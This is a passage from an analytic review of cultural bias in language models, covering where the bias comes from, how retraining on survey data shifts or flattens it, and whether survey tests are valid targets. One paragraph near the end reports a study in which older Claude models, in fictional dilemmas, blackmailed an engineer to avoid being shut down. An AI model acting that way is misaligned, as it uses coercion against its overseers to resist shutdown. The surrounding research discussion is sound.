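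They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Because these experiments started from tuned versions of the models, the evidence linking the difference to pretraining comes from the check on the base versions.

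Nobody compared these scores with the values of any country, though freedom against love sounds much like individualism against family duty. One-word replies are also very different from advice about a marriage. And the study explains a difference between two American companies' models, while this section is about the bias they share.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a more direct test. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's, three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question affects the answer. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should show similar biases.

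Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104, and by instruction data 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains the biases very well. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for some of the resemblance between models with the same base. But the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

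*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) finds that models acquire social stereotypes mostly early in pretraining. Cultural values may not behave like these stereotypes or like anchoring. They could depend more on the example answers used in fine-tuning, because these show the model directly what good advice looks like.

### How both stages can contribute

The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning amplifies leanings that models acquire in pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports a similar effect for misleading cues, such as a wrong answer that the user suggests. Most base models rarely followed the cues, but their internal activations already contained a weak version of the pattern that makes tuned models follow them. Tuning made that pattern three to five times stronger. A base model that seems unbiased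 may therefore still contain a weak bias that fine-tuning could strengthen.

The mathematics of preference tuning with a reward model shows how a small lean can grow. In the idealized case that Christian and colleagues describe, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability = base probability × exp(s × reward) / Z

The constant s sets how strongly training favors high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model tells users to follow their heart 60% of the time and to listen to their family 40%. If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60 to 40. If s is 2 and the first answer earns one point more, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and fine-tuning widens the base model's existing split to 92 to 8.

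In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) compared Western and Chinese models and found that the Western ones consistently put "Autonomy" first, while the Chinese ones favored "Harmony". They attribute this difference to "cultural imprinting", first in pretraining and then in training on human feedback.

Only the difference between the Western and Chinese models was measured. The two-stage explanation is a plausible inference, but either stage alone could have produced the same difference. The difference also fits poorly with Luther and Brown's results, in which DeepSeek's models were closer to the United States than to China.

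### Why separate companies might converge

Competitors may end up with similar models because they train on much of the same web text. Biderman and colleagues note that powerful models, such as DeepSeek, increasingly learn from large amounts of both English and Chinese, so a Chinese company's model still learns from a lot of English text. The base Qwen2.5 models fit this explanation. When answering in English, they named the United States between 385 and 606 times and China at most 67 times. Meta's base models named the United States fewer than 200 times.

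Shared text could also explain why models write so little about some places. Across the 24 languages in the Japan study, models named more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, the public web archive (rank correlation 0.84). But shared text doesn't easily explain the preference for Japan, since the base models named Japan only half as often as the United States.

Another explanation is that companies hire similar annotators and give them similar guidelines. Some evidence suggests that training on the same preferences makes models more alike. As Christian and colleagues trained their reward models on the same data, the Gemma version came to score words such as "choice" more highly, while the Llama version came to favor "families" and "marriages" more. But Bhatia and colleagues found that annotators' choices in common datasets contain little information about values. None of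 these studies compares the annotators or guidelines of different companies, so this explanation remains mostly a guess.

Models may also learn from one another's outputs. Bhatia and colleagues found direct evidence of this when their Llama and Qwen models picked up the outlook of answers that OpenAI's models had written. Developers who use such data to teach a model to follow instructions can import another company's values without meaning to. It is unclear how much the largest companies do this. Training on another model's outputs also wouldn't always make models alike, since the study's two datasets both came from OpenAI's models but pushed opinions in different directions.

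The bias toward Japan might also come from training on other models' outputs. If one widely used model tended to give Japanese examples, every model trained on its answers could pick up the same tendency. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the fine-tuning instructions, and OLMo's data would be a good place to start because it is public.

### An experiment that could settle it

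To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers would need fine-tuning datasets that differ only in their cultural source. They could have people in Nigeria and people in the United States answer the same few thousand requests in English, with the same instructions about length and format. They would then fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set and ask both copies for advice without naming a country. Jinnai's experiment with Japanese and English speakers' moral judgments came close to this, but its two datasets contained different sentences from different crowdsourcing sites.

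The reverse experiment would pretrain two models on text from different cultures, matched as closely as possible for language, subject and quality, and fine-tune both on the same answers. Combining the two experiments gives four models. Call the base models A and B and the sets of answers 1 and 2, so that A1 is the score of base model A after training on set 1:

effect of fine-tuning = [ (A1 − A2) + (B1 − B2) ] / 2

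effect of pretraining = [ (A1 − B1) + (A2 − B2) ] / 2

Suppose people from both countries rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the average ratings were 4.2 for A1, 3.4 for A2, 3.9 for B1 and 3.1 for B2. Changing the fine-tuning answers would shift the advice by 0.8 points, and changing the pretraining text would shift it by 0.3. If the answers made a large difference to one base model and hardly any to the other, neither average shift would mean much, and the remedy would have to be chosen for each model.

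Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pretraining text in their study but rejected it as too costly and unrealistic. That is true for a model the size of Claude or GPT, but Mukherjee and colleagues have already trained small models from scratch on news with one continent left out. Fine-tuning such models on the same set of answers would be a cheap first version of the reverse experiment, although news articles contain much less personal advice than the open web. Researchers would also have to repeat each fine-tuning run several times, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases changed substantially with the random seed alone.

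## Whether retraining removes bias or moves it

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for everyone, so a correction meant for one group can change the answers other groups get. An average over all groups may hide this. Czolgowski and Iyasele looked for such side effects in a small experiment.

### Three models and a question about God

Researchers compared Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on the World Values Survey (WVS) question about the importance of God, which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which Wave 7 of the survey didn't cover.

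Three countries, two sexes, four age groups and three levels of education make 72 groups, 63 of which had at least ten survey respondents. Each model answered 100 times as a member of each group. The table shows the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
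| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to respondents from its own country. Qwen was furthest from Chinese respondents, by almost four steps on the scale, because it tended to answer 7 or 8 even when answering as a Chinese person. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect preference tuning is the cause, since annotators may have marked down answers that sounded dismissive of religion. This is a guess because they didn't test a base model, and Qwen was also much smaller than the other two models.

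The low distances for China are not very impressive, because so many Chinese respondents answered 1 that a model giving that answer every time would be only (2.8 − 1) / 9 = 0.20 away. Gemma did no better than this, and Bielik did only slightly better. The researchers also say that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group in all three countries. That would put it about 0.47 from Chinese respondents, so either the description or the score must be wrong.

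### Training on the worst-matched groups

The researchers then chose the five groups that each model matched worst, allowing for the uncertainty in small samples. Bielik's five were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese men. They used LoRA to train each model on its five groups' answers to survey questions unrelated to religion, which gave 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. In each example, the correct answer was the group's most common one. They left out Gemma because the software running it gave no access to its weights.

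Keeping religion out of the training data was a good choice because it meant Bielik couldn't have simply memorized better answers about God. Its answers improved for all five groups, by 16.8% on average, as their distance from people's answers fell from 0.342 to 0.284. They were still about two and a half steps away. Qwen got worse for four of its five groups, and its average distance rose by 13.9%.

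For the 58 groups that Bielik wasn't trained on, the average distance rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. But this average combines large changes in opposite directions. The distance grew for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups and shrank for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups. Bielik had moved its answers up the scale for everyone, which brought them closer to those of Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans.

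The next table combines the trained and untrained groups, using the published changes.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States | All 63 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, before → after | 0.173 → 0.250 | 0.249 → 0.217 | 0.288 → 0.277 | 0.232 → 0.245 |
| Qwen, before → after | 0.436 → 0.520 | 0.286 → 0.285 | 0.348 → 0.301 | 0.357 → 0.375 |

Bielik's five worst-matched groups were now all Chinese, four aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. For the least educated men over 65, the distance rose from about 0.125 to 0.439. None of the five American groups had been above 0.365.

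Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved bias from one group to another. If anything, this understates the problem, because average bias across all 63 groups increased. Americans as a whole gained little, since results for the 12 American groups outside the training set got slightly worse on average.

### Whether Bielik learned anything about Americans

Qwen's results cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that Bielik improved because it had learned how these Americans answer surveys in general. Training on Chinese answers reduced Qwen's distance from Americans by 0.047, while training on American answers reduced Bielik's by only 0.011. Qwen also moved further up the scale for the Chinese group it matched worst, which is the wrong direction, since most people in China say God is unimportant. Both models seem to have drifted towards higher numbers whichever country's answers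 they were trained on.

A drift of this kind could produce an improvement as large as Bielik's. Before training, 90% of its answers for one American group were 5. Suppose 60% of a group answers 7 or higher and 30% answers 5 or lower. If the model switches from always saying 5 to always saying 7, it gets two steps closer to the 60% and two steps further from the 30%:

reduction in distance = 2 × (0.60 − 0.30) / 9 = 0.067

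Bielik's average reduction was 0.058. A model can evidently gain that much by picking a different number, without learning anything about who believes what.

The significance test doesn't settle the matter because it treats the five groups as independent evidence, although one training run changed them all. The study also tested only one question, so Bielik's answers on work or marriage may have shifted differently. Using Slovakia in place of Poland matters less, because the researchers compared the Slovak groups with real Slovak answers. The substitution mainly weakens the claim that Bielik doesn't favor its home country.

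The harm to Chinese groups is easier to avoid than the word "moved" suggests. A service could load Bielik's adapter only for American users and leave everyone else with the original model. It would have to know who is American, though, and 6 of the 12 American groups outside the training set got worse too. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a penalty during training:

total loss = error on the chosen groups + λ × distance from the other groups

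A larger λ protects the other groups more but leaves less room to help the chosen ones. They haven't tried it yet.

### Training on many countries at once

Another way to avoid improving a model for one country while making it worse for another is to train it on data from all of them. *Aligned but Flattened* tests this with six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took 20 WVS respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models each person's answers to 31 questions. They then tested the models on other respondents, describing each one's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status in the prompt.

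They scored the similarity of two answers, a and b, to a question with K ordered options as:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (K − 1)

If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. "Alignment" is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. "Diversity" is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both are reported out of 100.

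Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity collapsed, and the models used fewer of the available options.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Options used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
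| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 3.6 |

After training, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer to a given question for nearly every person described in the prompt, whether Jordanian or New Zealander. This was often, but not always, the most common human answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said somewhat, while nearly all the tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much". That answer is next to the most common one on the scale, so it is still close to what most people said.

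Part of this trade-off comes from the alignment score. Suppose that 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of people choose the four options on a scale. A model that always picks the second option scores 80, while one that reproduces those percentages exactly but can't tell which person holds which view scores 72. A developer who selects models by this score will therefore tend to favor models whose answers vary less.

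The test conditions may also exaggerate the collapse. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. A model that had correctly learned a 60–40 split would give the majority answer every time. The untuned models' answers varied more at the same setting, so the fall in variety is real, but some of the lost variety may survive in the tuned models' probabilities. The training and test questions were also the same, which made it easy to do well by learning one popular answer to each.

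The researchers warn that fine-tuning could marginalize minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, three models matched this group better and three matched it worse. When the researchers left American and Australian respondents out of the training data, all six models matched it worse, which is evidence against the idea that Western answers crowd out Nigerian ones.

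### Variety within a country

Diversity in that study means differences between countries. A model could preserve those differences and still make all Nigerians sound alike. Ziaei measured variety within countries using the spread ratio, which is 1 when a model's answers vary as much as people's do. General fine-tuning had already lowered this ratio in Tulu 3 70B. Ziaei then trained the model on WVS answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested it on six questions it hadn't seen.

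The share of people whose answers it predicted correctly rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.73 for the United States and 0.11 for Nigeria. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 people. In Kenya the real average was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means never. (GPT-4o also answered "never" for everyone, so survey training isn't the only cause.)

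Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per person, because people with the same description often disagree. If each guess is the average answer for people who fit the description, then:

spread ratio of the best guesses = √(share of the variation that the descriptions explain)

Descriptions that explain 10% of the variation give a ratio of √0.10, or about 0.32. Ziaei estimates an average of 0.31 for the descriptions in the study. The American ratio is far above this and the Nigerian one far below, so the model made Nigerians look more alike than the descriptions required.

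Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more random, changed only 3.7% of them and barely moved the spread ratio, from 0.50 to 0.51. This model was nearly certain of its answers, at least after DPO. Ziaei also tried replacing 5% of its answers with those of a smaller untuned model, which raised Nigeria's ratio from 0.13 to 0.36 on the part of the data used for that test. But random mistakes also increase variety, so a higher ratio doesn't mean that the added opinions belong to the right people.

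Training on survey data brought the model's answers closer to people's overall, reducing the average Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55 steps on the answer scale. That improvement may outweigh the loss of variety for someone who wants only a country's typical answer, but the loss would badly mislead someone testing a policy on simulated Nigerians.

### Training on everyone's answers

A model trained on the most common answer has no reason to learn the others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the full split of opinion among Americans instead. Asked what priority the government should give to more spending on education, 54% called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. For a question with options A, B and so on, the training loss is:

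loss = −[ share(A) × log probability(A) + share(B) × log probability(B) + … ]

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of the public who chose each answer. Training on the most common answer would push the model towards answering "top priority" every time, which is a normalised distance of 0.21 from the public's answers.

Across about 1,500 questions, the original model's average distance from public opinion was 0.22. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. More than half of this gain may have little to do with opinions, because making the original model less certain, with one temperature setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17.

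Jo also trained versions of the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or technology, and tested them on the others. Nearly every combination improved. Training on politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the model used real links between opinions. But a model that had only learned to be less certain would also improve on most topics, so the widespread improvement is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. All the data were American, and the model had only 1 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training needn't erase disagreement, but not that the method works across cultures.

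### Cultural distinctions and facts

Survey training can also fail to distinguish between cultures when each has its own adapter. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that an adapter trained on a culture's survey answers was often not the best at recognizing offensive language in that culture. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the Spanish adapter, trained on Argentine and Mexican answers, was the best of the ten for eight cultures, including Arab, Bengali, German and Turkish. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter scored 42% as high as the Spanish one.

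A single adapter trained on all ten cultures scored 34.6 out of 100, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters for each culture and 30.0 for the model without fine-tuning. If the separate adapters had learned what people in each culture find offensive, training on all the cultures together should have lowered the score. More practice at giving usable answers would better explain the increase.

Adilazuarda and colleagues used MMLU, a general knowledge test, to check whether the survey training damaged factual knowledge. They write that the instruction-tuned Llama improved, but their results show its average score falling from 45.4 to 42.8. The base version's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, and its scores ranged from 20 with the Turkish adapter to 49 with the Bengali one, a larger gap than Turkish or Bengali values should cause on subjects like chemistry.

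Much of this variation probably reflects how the models answered rather than their cultural knowledge. Llama's score fell to 19.6 after training on NormAd's etiquette stories alone, when 72% of its answers were unusable. Training on survey answers, NormAd and Wikipedia articles together raised it to 52.6, well above the untrained model's score. This mixture protected the test score best, but it also gave the lowest cultural distinctiveness of any survey-based mixture for Gemma and Qwen, and it didn't improve Llama's distinctiveness over survey answers alone.

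### From survey answers to conversations

Few users ask a chatbot survey questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Retraining that improves a model's survey score helps someone deciding whether to accept an arranged marriage only if it also changes the model's advice.

Jo's experiment suggests that a large gain on opinion surveys may not change how a model discusses opinions in conversation. The original and trained models each answered eight ordinary questions 100 times, including "What are your thoughts on the death penalty?" and a request for a short story. Jo saw no discernible difference between them, because the training had changed only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on. Eight questions are too few to rule out a subtle change. Training on whole replies, as Zhang and colleagues did with everyday requests, is more likely to affect what users read.

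Research on a problem unrelated to culture suggests that training on examples resembling a test can improve a model's score without improving its behavior elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

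Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, produced equally good results on the test and better results on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think this worked because the model learned the reasons for good behavior as well as examples of it.

Cultural values may not work the same way, because Anthropic was teaching one set of principles, while people in Lagos disagree about marriage and have different reasons for their views. A developer could still compare training on survey answers with training on conversations that explain why some families arrange marriages and why some children refuse. If training on the explanations improved advice on subjects outside the training data, that would be much better evidence of cultural learning than another WVS score.

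### What a sound test would include

Bielik's results would have looked like a success if the researchers had checked only the five groups they trained on. A sound test has to cover every group the model might serve and report how each one's results changed, including those of the worst-matched groups before and after retraining. It should use many questions on subjects that weren't in the training data.

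It also needs a control. Researchers could train copies of the same model on American answers and on Chinese answers, in equal numbers and with the same questions, and compare how much each copy improves for Americans:

cultural effect = improvement after training on American answers − improvement after training on Chinese answers

If both copies improve by 15%, the model has learned something other than American values. Training a third copy on scrambled answers would show how much of the improvement comes from practice with the format. Researchers should train each version several times, since differences between single runs could be due to chance rather than the data.

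Researchers should compare the full range of the model's answers with the range of people's answers, using the sampling temperature that users will get, and report the average and the spread separately. They should also test the model's general knowledge, math and safety, and count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

Finally, the retrained model should be tested on the advice it gives in ordinary conversations, both with and without the user's country in the prompt. People from that country should compare its replies with the original model's without knowing which model wrote each one. These raters should include people who disagree with the majority in their country, because a correction that works only for typical Nigerians, for example, would still fail many others in Nigeria.

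## Whether national survey answers are the right target

Most tests of cultural bias score a model by how close its answers come to a country's survey answers. Retraining can raise that score without helping anyone if the test is unreliable or if the country's answers were the wrong target. These problems are separate, because even a perfectly reliable test wouldn't settle what a model should tell a woman whose family has found her a husband.

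### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often had an effect larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. The country a model seems closest to could therefore depend on the order in which a researcher lists the answers.

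They found similar instability in a task closer to real use. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. Requiring a reason before the rating had an effect of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, on preferences between long-term and short-term styles, but only 0.015 on preferences related to power distance. Some ratings also depended on whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers think these roles shouldn't matter. That is debatable because a manager and an applicant may want different things from a letter.

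The letters that label the options matter too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a U.S. census survey to 43 models and measured how strongly each model favored the option labeled "A":

A-bias = probability of choosing "A" − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. The researchers shuffled the answers so that each one appeared as option A, and found that the order substantially biased every model's responses. After they averaged over the different orders to remove this bias, the base models spread their answers almost evenly whatever the question. They were about as likely to say that a person had given birth in the past year as to say that she had not. Fine-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

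A model's answers on a census form are guesses, which is unsurprising because it has no health insurance or children to report. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey (WVS): models looked most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Earlier research had concluded that base models best represented lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. These groups' answers were closer to random than those of other income, political and religious groups.

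Suppose, for example, that a model picks each of four ordered options equally often. People's answers split 30–30–20–20 in one country and 70–20–5–5 in another. The normalised Wasserstein distance from the model's answers is 0.07 for the first country and 0.35 for the second, so the model seems to share the first country's values even though its answers express no values.

Order effects don't explain every difference between models and people. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering the options substantially changed six models' choices, but no order made them resemble people's choices.

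### Forced choices, refusals and middling answers

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries. They also got a ranking when every option expressed some preference, but when they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of stated preferences when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

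Forced-choice questions at least show which answer a model picks when it can't stay neutral, and people asking for advice often want a recommendation. A neutral option can hide a model's leaning, since a model that answers "depends" on a questionnaire may still tell every user to follow their heart.

Refusals can hide a model's cultural lean. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training makes models likely to refuse questions about subjects such as abortion and homosexuality, which are among the questions that best distinguish countries. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. After the Arabic model AceGPT refused one question, they reworded it to ask about "the role of God", and it became the least reliable of their ten questions. When they restored the original wording, it ranked sixth.

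Middling answers can create a lean as well as hide one. On the question about the importance of God, a model that avoids taking a position by answering 5 will look secular compared with Americans and devout compared with Chinese people. But middling answers can't explain all of the lean towards self-expression. Four of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, including GPT-4o, consistently rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10. And when Dang and colleagues replaced direct questions with dilemmas, their three small models leaned further towards secular and self-expression values.

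### What survives without multiple choice

A questionnaire written for people may not measure the same thing in a model. *GYROval* cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but the models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Much of what looks like a model's personality on such a test may be a general tendency to agree.

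Even the finding that models keep the same rank order across topics and roles may reflect the order of the answer options, which *GYROval* never varied. Among the 141 items that the researchers could classify by wording, the answer that raised a model's score came second in 129. A model that favored second options would score higher under every condition, and that preference could keep its rank stable. A pilot test found no substantial order effects, but the researchers no longer have its details and plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

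The best evidence for a shared lean therefore comes from tests in which models write freely. Models leaned towards individual choice in both Zhang and colleagues' everyday requests and Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, and the order of options can't explain that. However, AI judges scored the answers in both studies. Random mistakes by the judges would only make a lean harder to detect, but a bias in their scoring could create one.

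*GYROval* also cites STONIC, a benchmark that compared the values models expressed in a questionnaire with those the same models expressed in written responses to situations. The median correlation was only 0.04. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor predictor of which values will guide its advice, even if both kinds of test find the same broad lean across models.

Khan and colleagues reject the conclusion that cultural testing is fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their test plans in advance, which would make it harder to pick the format that gives the most striking result.

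### Three kinds of pluralism

More reliable tests would not settle how a model should handle people's differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

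Comparing a model's range of answers with a national survey tests only distributional pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues recommend for simulating a population or trying out a survey before giving it to real people. For a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, they ask whose distribution it should match, and they note that for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

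*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. Both steer a model towards a perspective, but steering it towards India's perspective can produce the opposite advice from steering it towards an individual Indian user's.

### One request and four possible targets

Suppose the user facing an arranged marriage is a woman in a country where most people favor obedience to parents. She feels no connection to the man her family chose and asks a chatbot what to do.

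One option is for a model to match the prevailing views in the user's country. *GYROval* describes how governments increasingly see reliance on foreign models' norms as a strategic risk, and how national programs call for models that fit local norms. A better argument than sovereignty is that local people know the likely consequences of a choice, such as what usually happens to a daughter who refuses her family's wishes. "Follow your heart" may be good advice where she can rent an apartment and keep her friends, but reckless where she can't.

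But matching a population isn't the same as advising one of its members well. Suppose that 70% of women in her position would accept the marriage after careful thought and 30% would refuse. A model that copied this split without knowing who was who would recommend acceptance to 70% of them and refusal to 30%. The share who got the advice that suited them would be:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A model that always recommended acceptance would suit 70% of the women. Its distance from the real split would be 0.30, but it would give better advice than the model with a perfect score of 0. The true share is probably lower than 70%, because women who write to a chatbot about their doubts are more likely than average to want to refuse.

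A second option is to present the range of reasonable views. The model could describe accepting, refusing, asking for more time or finding a relative who will support her. Sorensen and colleagues think this approach suits advice because it encourages people to deliberate. The model also doesn't have to guess what she wants.

It is hard to decide which answers count as reasonable. By the researchers' definition, an answer can qualify if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it or if there is some evidence for it. Refusal clearly belongs on the list if 30% of her country would support it, but if only 2% would, a strict threshold based on local opinion could exclude the answer she most needs to hear. A loose threshold creates false balance by giving weak views the same standing as strong ones. The researchers suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note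 that current models struggle to do this. A frightened person may also need more help than a list of options.

The third option is to follow the woman's own values, in line with Jeripity Venkata's view that the right response depends on what users want. The model could help a woman who cares most about staying close to her family find out whether she could be happy with this man, and help one who cares most about choosing her own partner plan how to refuse. Her answer to a follow-up question about her values would matter much more than her country.

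The strongest objection to following a user's own values is that people don't form them in isolation. A user may say she wants to obey her relatives because they have told her for months that she is being unrealistic. A model that accepts whatever she says could reinforce that pressure, but one that looks for a "real" preference behind her words may replace her preference with its own. Following her values also requires her to state them, and if she gives only her nationality, the model may fall back on a stereotype.

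The fourth option is to keep some values the same everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues accept a limited version of this, in which developers may rule out some perspectives and unsafe answers. In this case, developers can use a widely accepted principle from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which requires the free and full consent of both spouses. A majority cannot give that consent on a spouse's behalf, however large it is.

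But a developer can easily stretch this principle too far. Insisting on consent doesn't mean advising her to refuse, because people can freely consent to arranged marriages. Telling everyone to "follow your heart" would also ignore that she could lose her home, her family's support or, in some places, her safety if she refuses. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's training on written principles that favor autonomy may help explain its individualist advice. He didn't test this, but if he is right, a value that a company considers universal could be part of the bias that other people object to.

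These options conflict less if the model keeps facts about her society separate from its recommendation. It could insist on her consent, ask what matters to her, and explain how families like hers tend to react to a refusal. Survey answers would be useful background for that explanation. Some of her relatives would still object that treating the decision as hers takes a side. They would be right, and better data can't resolve that disagreement.

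### Who the survey answers describe

The survey answers may not even be about her problem. None of the Inglehart–Welzel map's ten questions is about who should choose an adult's spouse. One of the ten is an autonomy index. According to IFFS's *Inglehart's values*, a list of the map's questions, the index depends on whether people mention "obedience" and "religious faith" and leave out "independence" and "determination" when they name qualities they want children to learn.

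Inferring a country's view of marriage from its view of obedience is risky. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. When they used only one or two, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. A country can therefore resemble its neighbor on one value and differ greatly from it on another.

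Researchers also disagree about whether survey answers can be compared across countries. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Sokolov, which found that only the "pro-choice" part of a widely used WVS index of emancipative values measures the same thing everywhere. Welzel, who created the index, argues that critics exaggerate this problem. If Sokolov is right, some differences between countries, and between a model and a country, come from how people understand the questions.

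National figures also hide disagreement within each country, which was wide in all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. An average can be especially misleading when opinion is divided. Earlier work by the *GYROval* team found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, gave individualist answers in some situations and collectivist ones in others. The team relates this to a theory that Russian society has two coexisting cultural cores. Averaging the answers would make both the models and Russian society look moderate.

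Few people match their national average, so a model that fails to match it may not be unusual. Khan and colleagues used software to optimize their cultural prompts, and the models' answers were still 1.94 times as far from people's as different countries' answers were from one another. But each country's answers are an average over many people, and such averages tend to be close together, so a randomly chosen person's answers would probably also be farther from their national average than countries' averages are from one another.

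The answers are also getting old. Wave 7 of the WVS began in Bolivia in January 2017, according to IHSN, and its American data are from the same year. People who are 24 now were about 14 when the wave began, so their age group is missing from the earliest surveys, while their parents' generation is well represented. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that a model could pass all their reliability checks and still misrepresent a population whose attitudes have since changed. A model trained on these answers would keep reflecting the older attitudes until someone retrained it.

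The World Values Survey is still useful because it is one of the few sources with comparable answers from so many countries, and because values often change slowly. It is more dependable as a record of differences between societies than as a guide to what a young person should do this year.

### How the target changes the remedy

A developer has to choose a target before choosing a remedy, because a method that serves one target can work against another.

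| Target | Most direct remedy | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A population's range of answers | More pretraining text from that population, or fine-tuning on the full split of its survey answers | Whether the model gives each answer as often as people do |
| The range of reasonable views | Fine-tuning on replies that combine several viewpoints | Whether replies include the reasonable views and leave out the others |
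| The user's own values | Follow-up questions, personal information in the prompt, or preference tuning for individual users | Whether users think the advice reflects what they said |
| Some values everywhere | Written principles used in preference tuning | Whether those values hold in every language and for every named country |

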